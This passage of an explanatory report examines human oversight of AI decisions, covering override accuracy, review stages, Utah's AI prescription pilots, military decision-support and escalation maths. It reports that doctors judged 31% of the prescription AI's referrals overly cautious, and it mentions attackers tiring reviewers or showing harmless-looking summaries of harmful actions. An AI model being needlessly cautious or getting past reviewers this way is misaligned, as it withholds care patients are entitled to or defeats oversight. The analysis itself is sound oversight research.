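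Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score also did better than the score would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the effect on injuries, because legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided. They had to estimate the algorithm's results from the cases that people decided. The comparison with workers who had no score is experimental, and its result is hard to reconcile with the view that discretion only adds noise.

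Differences between the two settings could explain the opposite results. The child-protection teams knew what the score contained, had information directly relevant to the decision, and had to discuss each case with colleagues. A judge who overrides because of an impression of the defendant in court may have none of these advantages.

### Whether the fact is specific

In supply-chain planning, companies commonly use software to forecast demand for each product and have planners adjust the forecasts for exceptional circumstances, such as a sales promotion, though planners can make adjustments for any reason. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with what customers then bought. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve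 it more, while smaller ones often made it worse.

The usual explanation is that planners make large changes for a specific reason, whereas small changes are often reactions to chance variation. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier working paper by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, reviews experiments that support this. Forecasters saw false patterns in random fluctuations and adjusted forecasts when they had no extra information. In one experiment, they continued even though the screen showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Adjustments were likely to help when they were based on reliable information about an event that the model had left out.

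The working paper also reports that the retailer's planners changed 8% of weekly forecasts in one group of products and 14% in another. The three manufacturers' planners changed 61%, 63% and 92% of their monthly forecasts. The food manufacturer, which had the highest figure, is unlikely to have had exceptional circumstances to consider for more than nine forecasts in ten. A high rate of overrides is a reason to ask what facts they are based on.

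Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and planners more often made them in the wrong direction, which suggests optimism about sales. They were also larger, with a median change of 20% among the manufacturers, compared with 14% for downward adjustments. A grid operator under pressure to avoid outages might show the opposite bias and accept a doubtful sensor as an excuse for inaction more readily than an equally doubtful reason to order an outage. The utility can check for this by comparing the accuracy of overrides in each direction.

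A company could respond by asking planners to name the event behind each change and rejecting changes below a minimum size. The size limit would sacrifice little, because small changes bring little benefit even when they are right.

### Whether people give the fact the right weight

A person who knows a real and specific fact can still reach a worse answer by combining it badly with the AI's output. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who estimated the probability of various medical conditions from chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the X-ray in one of four setups: alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had.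 According to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data, there were 324 X-rays. In the first of three versions of the experiment, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each setup.

Clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy. AI predictions did not improve it on average, even though they were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's. This improved accuracy when the AI was confident or the radiologist was unsure, and reduced it when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident. Accuracy here means agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

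Agarwal and colleagues trace the result to two errors. The first, automation neglect, is giving the AI's evidence too little weight. It can be written as raising the AI's likelihood ratio to a power *b*, where 1 is correct and a smaller number means under-weighting:

odds after the AI's output = odds before × (likelihood ratio)^*b*

Suppose an operator starts from System B's 20%, or odds of 0.25, and receives System A's independent evidence with its ratio of 21. She should reach 84%. If *b* is 0.5, she multiplies her odds by about 4.6 and reaches 53%. She has underweighted the evidence but moved in the right direction. Agarwal and colleagues show that when people make only this underweighting error, AI assistance still improves their decisions.

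The second error, signal dependence neglect, is more damaging. The radiologist and the AI study the same X-ray, so much of what the AI detects is already in the radiologist's estimate, and the correct ratio counts only what the AI adds. In the invented example, an operator might read the oil temperature herself, combine it with the base rate and get 70%. If she then treats System A's 70% as separate evidence, she gets odds of 1/9 × 21 × 21 = 49, or a probability of 98%, from a single temperature reading. This error can make a person less accurate with AI advice than without it.

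The AI in this experiment came from a 2019 paper, and hospitals can now use more accurate ones. Giving a more accurate AI too little weight would reduce diagnostic accuracy by more, and a better AI wouldn't by itself stop radiologists from counting the same X-ray twice.

Other recent research points to similar errors. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model the effect of AI advice as depending on what the AI adds to a person's knowledge and how far the person neglects the overlap between the two sources. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI gave a qualitative recommendation instead of a probability, and participants again gave it too little weight. They gave it more weight when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in their first estimate. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky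 (2025) found that people under-used AI predictions mainly because they overrated their own information, and to a lesser extent because they underrated the AI.

If overconfidence is the main cause, telling people how accurate the AI is will correct only part of the error. The organisation would also have to show them how accurate they are themselves.

Another common mistake is to use the same weights in every case. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked participants to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions available. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's using a constant weight, whether or not they knew anything useful that the algorithm did not. This raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

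For example, suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products. A planner knows that a promotion not accounted for in the algorithm's forecast will add 40 units to the first product's sales, so she forecasts 140. She has no special information about the second and guesses 80. If she averages her forecasts with the algorithm's, she will predict 120 and 90, when she should have predicted 140 and 100. Averaging gives the algorithm too much weight for the first product, where she has information it lacks, and too little for the second.

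Two remedies reduced the error in further experiments. Telling participants which facts the algorithm used cut it by 25%, even when they couldn't see how the algorithm worked. Training them to stop averaging, and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, cut it by 34%. Both remedies need few resources. The first shows people whether the system already had the fact, and a utility could apply it by listing System A's inputs beside its output.

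The overlap between a person's errors and the AI's also limits what she can gain, even if she is careful. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a decision-maker who is unsure how good the AI's information is compared with her own. If the errors in the two sources are negatively correlated, meaning they tend to err in opposite directions, she can combine the sources in a way that guarantees an improvement. This is unlikely when she works from the same material as the AI, but more likely when she has operational context, because that information comes from elsewhere.

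### Testing whether people add information

An organisation can use past cases to test whether its people's judgments contain useful information that is missing from its models' best predictions. Comparing the accuracy of people and models can't show this, because a person who is less accurate overall may still know something useful about a few cases.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, do this by sorting cases into groups within which the models cannot tell the cases apart. They begin with a set of models, *F*, that the organisation could realistically use. A group of cases is indistinguishable if no model in *F* makes predictions that are more than negligibly related to the outcomes within the group. An algorithm can find such groups from past data. The test then measures whether people's predictions, *Ŷ*, vary with the outcomes, *Y*, inside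 each group:

Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*) = mean of *Y* × *Ŷ* − (mean of *Y*) × (mean of *Ŷ*)

If this covariance is large enough, no model in *F* can fully explain what the person knows about the outcome.

Suppose the utility in the invented example finds 200 past alarms that all its models rate at about 30% and can't distinguish further. The operator had marked 60 of these alarms as worrying before seeing any model output.

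| Operator's earlier judgment (invented example) | Alarms | Failures | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Not worrying | 140 | 30 | 21% |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 30% |

With "worrying" and "failed" scored as 1, the covariance is 30/200 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.06. If her judgments had been unrelated to the outcomes, about 18 of the 60 worrying alarms would have preceded a failure, give or take 3. The actual number was 30, which is strong evidence that she had information the models lacked.

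The result also lets the software use her judgment within this group, replacing 30% with 50% when she is worried and 21% when she isn't. Because 21% is below the 25% threshold, her judgment changes the decision for 140 of the 200 alarms.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes a related test that expresses the added information as a payoff. It compares the best result an organisation could achieve using the AI's inputs alone with the best it could achieve using the person's decisions as well. Going by the models alone, the utility would order an outage for each of the 200 alarms, at a cost of 200 units. With the operator's judgments, it would order 60 outages and accept 30 failures, at a cost of 60 + 30 × 4 = 180 units. Her judgments save 0.1 units per alarm, which the utility can compare with the cost of her time.

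A positive result can have different explanations, depending on the models in *F*. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), a companion paper, takes the choice of models as given but notes that different choices lead to different insights about expertise. If *F* contains only simple models, the operator may just be using the temperature and load data better than they do, and a better model could replace her contribution. If *F* includes every model that could plausibly use those data, she probably has information from elsewhere.

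The records must also include outcomes for the cases where someone acted. When the utility takes a transformer out of service, it may never learn whether the transformer would have failed. Bail data have the same gap, because a detained defendant cannot miss a court date. Angelova and colleagues had to develop new methods to deal with it. The utility could have engineers inspect each transformer it takes out of service and record whether the transformer was close to failing.

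A person can pass the test and still make bad overrides. The radiologists had useful information in the clinical history but combined what they knew badly with the AI's predictions. In such a case, the organisation should collect the person's judgment and use software to combine it with the AI's predictions.

### Correcting the input instead of the output

The operator can often give the system the missing fact and let it recalculate. If she gets a hand-held temperature reading, she should enter it in place of the sensor's figure and rerun System A. She then doesn't have to guess how a lower temperature would change the 70%, and any other software that uses the same reading is corrected too.

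This works only if the system can use the fact. A model whose training data never recorded sensor replacements has no basis for interpreting one, and a note in a free-text field may have no effect on its output. In that case the utility can build the sensor calculation, which people tend to get wrong, into the software that combines the two outputs. The operator would estimate the chance of a fault from what she knows and enter it, and the software would turn 84% into 55% or 31%.

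Whether to build a fact into the software should depend on how often it recurs. Crews replace sensors regularly and log the work, so the utility can have the software read the log and apply the correction automatically. If a crane has just struck the transformer, nobody will have enough past cases to estimate the effect, so the operator should override the forecast. Her record of why she did so may help the utility notice that a supposedly rare fact keeps recurring.

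Some facts come up constantly but can't go into the system. Clinical history is useful to radiologists in almost every case, but Agarwal and colleagues note that logistical and privacy constraints make it hard to obtain for training an AI. Only a person can bring facts like these to the decision.

Once the system accounts for a fact, people have to stop adjusting for it. If the software has already lowered the estimate to 55% because the sensor is new, an operator who lowers it again for the same reason counts the sensor twice, and might keep a transformer in service even though it is more likely than not to fail. The display should therefore show that the 55% already allows for the new sensor.

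## Choosing the stage at which a person reviews

The operator in the invented example can allow for the new sensor only if someone asks her while the decision is still open. The utility can have a person review at six stages: when it sets the system's rules, when the system proposes a plan, before each action, when an unusual case comes up, in an audit afterwards, and when someone affected appeals. A person who reviews at a later stage knows more about the particular case but has fewer choices left.

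### Rules, plans and single actions

Suppose the invented utility lets software order outages by itself. Before launch, its engineers choose the 25% threshold, the data each system receives, the number of transformers that may be out at once, and the situations in which the software must call an operator. They can still change all of this, or decide not to use the software. They have cost figures and records of past alarms, but they can't know that a crew will replace a particular sensor next March. The engineers' work might take 80 hours, or about 29 seconds per alarm over 10,000 alarms.

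Reviewing the rules catches errors that would otherwise recur across cases. If someone had entered a threshold of 50% instead of 25%, the software would leave a transformer in service at a 40% chance of failure, at an expected cost of 1.6 units, when taking it out of service would cost 1. Setting limits beforehand is also the only way to prevent errors when people are too slow to intervene. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, gives the example of balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds.

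A plan is a sequence of steps, such as next week's outages, that the system proposes before carrying out any of them. The reviewer can remove steps, reorder them or ask for another plan, and can spot problems that arise only when steps are combined. Two outages might each be harmless but together leave a hospital dependent on one power line. Reading a plan of 20 outages might take half an hour, compared with 100 minutes for 20 separate five-minute checks.

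After a reviewer approves a plan, conditions can change before the system carries it out. If the operator approves Thursday's outage on Monday and a crew replaces the sensor on Wednesday, she will have approved the outage without considering the new sensor. So plan review suits connected steps in fairly stable conditions, and the software should send the plan back to the reviewer if the plan or the conditions change. Whether reviewers reject bad plans more often than bad single actions is a separate question.

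A person who approves a single action has the most recent information. She can stop an outage on the wrong transformer or at the wrong moment, and she can use facts that only local staff know. But she may overlook harm that builds up over many steps when each step looks acceptable. She will also miss every failure to act, because software that wrongly leaves a transformer in service sends her nothing to approve.

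The time needed for approvals grows with the number of actions, so this stage suits actions that are rare, costly or hard to undo, and that can wait for an answer. Scrapping a transformer qualifies, but adjusting the speed of its cooling fans doesn't.

### Exceptions, audits and appeals

With escalation, the operator sees only the exceptions, such as a conflict across the 25% threshold or a low-confidence output. She can still change the outcome, and because she sees fewer cases, she can spend longer on each. This works for frequent decisions if the escalation rule covers the cases that need her. The rule will still miss a sensor replacement unless the software reads the maintenance log.

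The utility also has to decide what happens if the operator doesn't answer, for example because they are busy with another alarm. Sharma and Pursiainen use "human-in-the-loop" for a system that can't proceed without approval, and "human-on-the-loop" for one that proceeds unless a supervisor intervenes. They recommend requiring approval when restoring service after a failure, where a mistake may cause major harm, and letting the system proceed under supervision for predictive maintenance. They base this advice on standards and earlier research, and did not test it.

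An auditor reviews decisions after the system has carried them out. She can correct the rules for later cases, and may be able to repair the damage when a decision is reversible, but she can't prevent the original error. She has the full record, often including the outcome, and usually has no deadline, so she can find patterns that are invisible in single cases, such as a run of needless outages just after sensor replacements. Her sample should include alarms on which the software took no action, since nobody reviewed those beforehand.

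Audits are better at finding common errors than rare ones. If 5 of 1,000 decisions are wrong and an auditor checks a random 10%, she has a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. Auditing suits frequent, reversible decisions where the organisation can tolerate some errors until the next audit. It is a poor main check on decisions where one error could kill someone.

In an appeal, the person affected asks someone to review the decision. The reviewer may be able to reverse it, and the appellant can supply facts the system lacked. A proper hearing might take hours, but only disputed cases need one. The main limitation is that people appeal only against errors that they notice and that harm them. A patient may complain if an AI system wrongly refuses her a medicine, but if it wrongly approves one she asked for, she has no reason to complain unless it makes her ill. An organisation that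 counted only appeals would miss this second kind of error.

Appeals also depend on records. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes an AI prescription service in Utah whose agreement with the state exempts the company from the usual duty to keep each patient's medical record and provide it to her. Patients keep their legal remedies, but a patient without the record would find it hard to show what information the system had when it made a mistake.

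### Whether approval at the end comes too late

Organisations often place the person at the end, assuming that whoever makes the final decision controls it. The objection is that earlier steps have already chosen the options and the evidence. This dispute is sharpest over military decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence and rank targets or courses of action for a commander. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point out that the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not these systems. They believe decision-support systems have escaped scrutiny because people wrongly presume that a system which only shapes the use of force leaves human judgment intact.

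Their illustrative case shows how much happens before the commander is involved:

1. Analysts ask a system to find targets. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts, and returns a ranked list with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm.
2. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. The system matches available aircraft and other platforms with munitions.
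3. The target prepares to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in position. The system's new option has a larger blast radius.
4. The commander and a military lawyer weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance that the target will escape.

The commander has a real but narrow decision to make, because the options no longer include sites that the system left off the list or forces that could arrive in twenty minutes. And if the estimate of civilian harm relies on an outdated record of who uses the building next door, the commander may base a careful decision on a wrong number.

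A simple calculation shows how this limits late review. Let *q* be the probability that the best option reaches the final list, and *r* the probability that the decision-maker picks it if it is there. She chooses the best option with probability *q* × *r*. Suppose that, in the invented example, software shows the operator three ways to relieve an overloaded line, with *q* at 80% and *r* at 90%. She chooses the best option 72% of the time. Training her to choose perfectly from the list would raise this only to 80%, while raising *q* to 95% without further training would raise it to about 86%.

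Human staff also narrow a commander's options, so this part of the problem existed before AI. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that AI makes it worse because it produces recommendations faster than people can verify them and may merge several analytical steps into one. When officers do those steps separately, each officer can question the previous step.

Defenders of final approval reply that only the last decision-maker has current context and is accountable for the result. The memo's example partly supports them, since the target began to move after the system produced its list. Someone who reviewed only the list would have approved a strike under conditions that no longer held. Accountability also gives the last decision-maker a reason to check, and that reason is weaker when responsibility is spread among analysts, software developers and data suppliers.

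Rosen and Anderson-Samways accept much of this. They want the Pentagon to name a specific person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement, and they want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. They disagree with the defenders about whether final approval is enough. That depends on whether the final decision-maker can reopen earlier choices by inspecting the sources, asking what the system excluded and sending the case back. A commander with two minutes can't do this, and holding that commander accountable won't restore the options that were excluded earlier.

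The memo gives stronger evidence of how these systems could fail than of which form of review would work. The technical failures it describes come from experiments with advanced AI models, and it doesn't compare early with late review in real operations. Reviewing everything at every stage would also take 40 hours of work a day, assuming 60 daily targets and ten minutes per target at each of four stages.

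Which parts of an analysis need fresh judgment can depend partly on the type of prediction. CSET separates predictions based on physical laws from those about human interactions, which lack accurate models and directly observed data. Engineers can test a blast-radius model before anyone uses it, so a commander need not rework it for every strike. Testing cannot remove the uncertainty about how the enemy will respond, so someone has to judge that at the time. CSET also recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which forces may use a system, and prepare their units to adjust its settings as conditions and tolerance for risk change. The people who do this are reviewing the rules, and they will also have to make final decisions.

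Critics make a similar argument about a civilian programme. Since January 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, has required advance approval for certain treatments in six states. Private companies use AI to check the requests, and a licensed clinician must make the final decision. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that critics consider this safeguard too weak because busy clinicians often defer to the AI. Use of the treatments fell by about 20% compared with other states, but researchers couldn't tell how much of the lost care was wasteful. If some doctors have stopped requesting treatments they expect to be refused, the reviewing clinician never sees those cases.

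### Reducing review as evidence accumulates

An organisation with a new system can begin by approving every action and rely more on audits as the system's track record grows. Utah is trying this with prescription renewals. In January 2026, the state let an AI service from the company Doctronic begin renewing existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, under an agreement that sets aside certain state rules. Under the plan, doctors first review renewals before they go to a pharmacy, then review them afterwards, and finally check only a sample.

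The first phase covers 250 cases, but accounts differ on what counts as a case. Healthesystems says the agreement covers the first 250 patients, followed by 1,000 whose renewals doctors review afterwards. Medical Economics (2026) reports 250 decisions in each drug class. The difference is large, because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs would average little more than one per drug.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the pilot's results for its first five months, which were published in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When the first doctor asked for more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a clinician, and doctors judged 31% of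 those referrals overly cautious.

The method behind the 97% figure favoured the AI. One doctor's approval was enough for a recommendation to count in the AI's favour, but it counted against the AI only if two doctors objected. The doctors worked from the information the AI had gathered, so they could judge its reasoning but might not notice if it had missed a fact. They also worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun its own review with ten volunteer clinicians.

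Nonalgorithmic cites later figures, covering January to September, from an investigation published by the radio station KUER. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Thirteen of the renewals that doctors reviewed raised safety concerns, and both doctors disagreed with the AI on each. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, they would make up more than 2% of that group. Doctronic reports no adverse events.

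Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare. The state's medical licensing board had asked for its immediate suspension in April. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that the state had kept the pilot going but removed two drugs from the list. About three months after the launch, an update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page noted no reports of serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit, because most measures of benefit belong to later phases. The published results therefore show how often doctors agreed with the AI while still approving every renewal, but can't show whether reviewing renewals afterwards would be safe.

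If 250 reviews found no serious errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1.2%. For a system that makes serious errors at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and setting this chance at 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. After 1,250 cases without a serious error, the limit would be 0.24%, or 240 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. A fixed number of reviews is enough to reveal common faults, but the number an organisation needs depends on how much harm a rare error would do.

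Adding reviews doesn't help when neither the AI nor the reviewer can see the relevant facts. The licensing board's chair, a family doctor, told the Associated Press that when he sees people after six months, he often finds that their medical history or situation has changed. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) makes the same objection and adds that laboratory tests may be overdue. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, found no evidence in public documents that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. They write that rules can't escalate a case based on data the system doesn't receive.

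A fair test would compare the AI with ordinary renewals, since a doctor may also renew a prescription without seeing the patient or all of her records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes this comparison in assessing whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records. If doctors usually renew with no more information than the AI has, the AI's missing information is a weaker argument against the pilot, though still a good reason to give the records to both doctors and the AI.

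Changes to the system also weaken the evidence from earlier reviews. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, after doctors judged some referrals overly cautious. The additional approvals would be borderline cases, and the earlier reviews would cover few of them. After such a change, doctors should go back to reviewing these cases in advance, even if they continue to check routine renewals afterwards.

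Utah has since approved pilots with different schedules. According to HealthDay, an acne service that began in October needs a doctor to check every prescription for its first 100 patients before it goes out. Prescriptions for the next 400 patients go out immediately and are checked weekly, and after that a doctor reviews at least 10% each month. The numbers are smaller than Doctronic's, but the service prescribes only creams and other skin treatments, which its chief executive says carry much less risk. Two other companies must get written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, so the state can look at the results first.

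A draft law that Utah officials posted in November would prevent companies from describing all these phases as the same kind of oversight. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that it defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, with authority to change or reject it. The draft lists five practices that don't qualify:

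- reviewing only some of the outputs;
- reviewing an output that the patient has already received;
- verifying nothing more than that the software worked or that someone filled in the form;
- allowing an output to go ahead by default if the clinician doesn't intervene;
- overloading the clinician, or allowing too little time or information for a proper judgment of each output.

Under this definition, Doctronic's second and third phases would not include meaningful review. The draft would still allow such systems, but only under a temporary agreement with the state that includes regular audits. This distinction seems sensible, because an audit can improve later renewals but comes too late for a patient who has already taken the wrong medicine.

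### Where organisations and agent platforms place review

Organisations outside medicine also vary the stage at which a person reviews AI output. *Beyond the Principle* (Ozturk and Hartzel, 2026) studied how eight organisations, some in regulated settings, oversee generative AI, and found three recurring arrangements. In the first, the AI makes recommendations and the people who use them verify them. In the second, people do the main task and the AI contributes between structured checkpoints. In the third, the AI carries out a sequence of steps by itself, while people supervise at set gates and handle exceptions.

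Ozturk and Hartzel link the choice to six characteristics of the task and argue that uniform oversight fails because tasks differ. Their qualitative study of eight organisations shows that all three arrangements exist and why managers find each workable. It doesn't measure how many errors each arrangement catches, so one that managers consider workable may still miss many.

Developers of AI agents have moved away from relying only on a yes-or-no prompt before each action. OpenAI's system card for its Operator agent describes three levels of control. The agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch actively while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each use of a tool, under a policy the developer sets. In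 both designs, people set some limits in advance and see only some of the actions.

In responses to a US government consultation, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both identified approval fatigue as a core weakness of requiring approval for every action, since users who see constant prompts begin to accept them without looking. Microsoft argued in its response that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit the same weakness by tiring reviewers out or showing them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. Reviewers therefore need to see what an action will do, not only the agent's description of it.

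Singapore's official framework for AI agents names four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits the user has set. Only the last can reflect operational context, and only if the user knows the relevant fact before the agent starts. An operator who hears about the new sensor halfway through a task needs a way to interrupt. Experienced users seem to work this way. In Anthropic's measurements, they let agents proceed without approval more often but also interrupt them more often. This may be a better use of their attention, though how often people interrupt doesn't show whether they do so at the right moments.

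Many of these designs let an agent earn more freedom through a good record, as Utah's pilots do. The record should come from the same type of action that the new freedom covers, because booking 500 meetings without a mistake gives no evidence about whether an agent can safely delete files.

Most decisions have more than one of the features in the table below, so they need review at more than one stage. When two rows conflict, the organisation should give more weight to whether it could undo a mistake than to the time a review would save.

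| Feature of the decision | Main review stage | Useful second check |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast for a person to intervene | Rules and limits | Audit |
| Many steps that depend on each other | Plan | Approval of any irreversible step |
| Rare, irreversible and able to wait | Single action | Earlier review of how the system chose the options |
| Frequent, with unusual cases that software can recognise | Exceptions | Audit of the routine cases |
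| Frequent and reversible | Audit | Return to approval in advance if errors rise |
| Harmful to someone who can recognise the error | Appeal, after one of the other stages | Audit of decisions that nobody disputes |
| Made by a new or recently changed system | Single action at first, if time allows | Planned move to audits as evidence grows |

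## Choosing which cases a person reviews

When software settles most cases by itself, the organisation has to decide which ones still go to a person. More review isn't always better, because reviewers also overturn correct outputs. Whether a review is likely to help depends mainly on how often the AI is wrong in that kind of case.

### When a review does more good than harm

Let *e* be the AI's error rate on a group of cases, *c* the reviewer's catch rate (the share of AI errors she detects and corrects), and *f* the share of correct outputs she wrongly overturns. For each case she reviews, she corrects *e* × *c* errors on average and creates (1 − *e*) × *f* new ones. If both mistakes cost the same, review helps only where the first number is larger, which means

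*e*/(1 − *e*) > *f*/*c*.

If reviewers catch 70% of the AI's errors and overturn 5% of its correct outputs, *f*/*c* is 0.071, and review reduces total errors only where the AI is wrong more than 6.7% of the time. At an error rate of 3%, 1,000 reviews correct 21 errors and create about 49. At 10%, they correct 70 and create 45.

A reviewer who catches few errors can still be useful if she rarely overturns a correct output. If she catches 20% of errors and overturns 0.5% of correct outputs, the break-even error rate is 2.4%. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors but overturns 20% of correct outputs helps only if the AI is wrong more than 18% of the time.

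When the two mistakes have different costs, the right-hand side changes. If correcting an error saves *S* and overturning a correct output costs *K*, review helps where

*e*/(1 − *e*) > (*f*/*c*) × (*K*/*S*).

In the invented transformer example, a failure in service causes 3 units more loss than an outage, and a needless outage causes a loss of 1 unit. When the software decides to leave a transformer in service, correcting a mistake saves 3 units and creating one loses 1, so the break-even error rate falls to 2.3%. When it orders an outage, correcting a mistake saves 1 unit and creating one loses 3, so the rate rises to 17.6%. An approval step that shows the operator only the outages therefore omits the decisions to leave a transformer in service, which are worth reviewing at a lower error rate.

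Counting the reviewer's time raises the break-even rate from 6.7% to 9.3% if either mistake causes a loss of 1 unit and each review takes time worth 0.02 units.

### An invented day of 1,000 cases

Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 cases in a day. Its error rate is 1% on 900 routine cases, 15% on 80 harder ones and 40% on the 20 hardest, so it makes 29 errors. One reviewer, with the same 70% and 5% rates as before, has time to study 60 cases.

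| Cases reviewed (invented example) | Errors corrected | Errors created | Net change in correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 at random | 1.2 | 2.9 | −1.7 |
| The 20 hardest and 40 of the harder ones | 9.8 | 2.3 | +7.5 |
| All 100 hard cases | 14.0 | 4.0 | +10.0 |
| All 1,000 | 20.3 | 48.6 | −28.3 |

The first two rows use the same person for the same number of hours. A second reviewer who studied the other 40 hard cases would add 2.5 correct outputs. A third, with only routine cases left, would correct 0.4 errors in 60 reviews and introduce 3 new ones. The last row is optimistic because it assumes people stay equally careful as the number of requests rises.

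These figures also assume that the reviewer is equally good on every group. That is doubtful, since cases that confuse an AI may confuse people too. If she caught only 40% of the errors among the 20 hardest cases and overturned 30% of the correct outputs, she would correct 3.2 errors and create 3.6. Her time would be better spent on the 80 harder cases. An organisation should therefore rank groups by the gain per review, which requires measuring *c* and *f* for each group as well as the AI's error rate.

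### What each escalation trigger misses

Nobody knows in advance which cases belong to the 40% group, so software has to rely on a trigger, a sign that a case may need human review.

| Trigger | What it is good at finding | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low AI confidence | Cases near the decision threshold | Confident errors, including those caused by a bad input |
| Disagreement between systems | Errors that only one system makes | Errors that both systems make |
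| High stakes | Mistakes that would be costly | Cheap errors that add up, and cases whose stakes the software misjudges |
| Unfamiliar input | Cases unlike the training data | Familiar-looking cases with a wrong or missing fact |
| Random sample | The error rate in every group | Nearly all individual errors |

If low confidence triggers human review, the organisation has to define it by how close an estimate is to its own decision threshold. The utility acts at 25%, so an alarm rated at 27% is a close call and one rated at 50% is not. In the transformer case, System A's 70% is far above the threshold, so this trigger would not send the alarm to the operator, even though it rests on a doubtful sensor.

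In the earlier invented table of two systems with overlapping errors, System A was wrong in 40 of the 80 disagreements and in 60 of the 920 agreed answers. Reviewing the disagreements would correct 28 errors and create 2. Reviewing the agreed answers would correct 42 and create 43, because their error rate of 6.5% is just below the break-even rate. Having this reviewer look for the errors that the trigger misses therefore wouldn't reduce the total number of errors.

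Shared misses are common in practice too. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined 1,760 readings of breast scans in which a person read after an AI. The human readers missed a cancer 45 times, and the AI had also missed it in 32 of those, so flagging disagreements between the two would not have identified those 32 for review.

High stakes justify review mainly when one mistake is much worse than the other. If a missed error is 100 times as harmful as a needless correction, the break-even rate falls from 6.7% to 0.07%. If both mistakes become 100 times as harmful, the rate stays at 6.7%, and the only change is that the reviewer's time matters less by comparison. A wrong operation and a wrongly cancelled one may both be serious mistakes, so high stakes alone don't show that a second look will help.

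A check for unfamiliar input covers only the differences its designers thought of. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested a Google system that didn't read scans of women with implants, or sets with other than four images. These and other exclusions removed 8.7% of women, whose scans two people would still have to read. The system accepted scans from Siemens machines, although these made up only 0.9% of its training images. On those scans, the share of cancers found was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI than without it. The group had only 35 cancers, so the difference may be due to chance.

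Random sampling is a poor way to correct errors, but it is the only trigger that shows which errors the others miss. Suppose the reviewer spends 5 of her 60 daily reviews on randomly chosen routine cases and only records what she finds. Reviewing five fewer of the harder cases means about 0.3 fewer correct outputs a day. After 20 days, she will have checked 100 routine cases. If outcomes later show who was right, she should find about one AI error at an error rate of 1%, but nearly seven if the rate has risen to the break-even level.

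The utility could bring in facts that only the operator knows by letting her call up any case and by having the software escalate every alarm that follows maintenance work.

### Testing which cases to automate

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment that tested the low-confidence trigger. American participants on an online platform judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates against the known answers. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and learned the right answer after each judgment.

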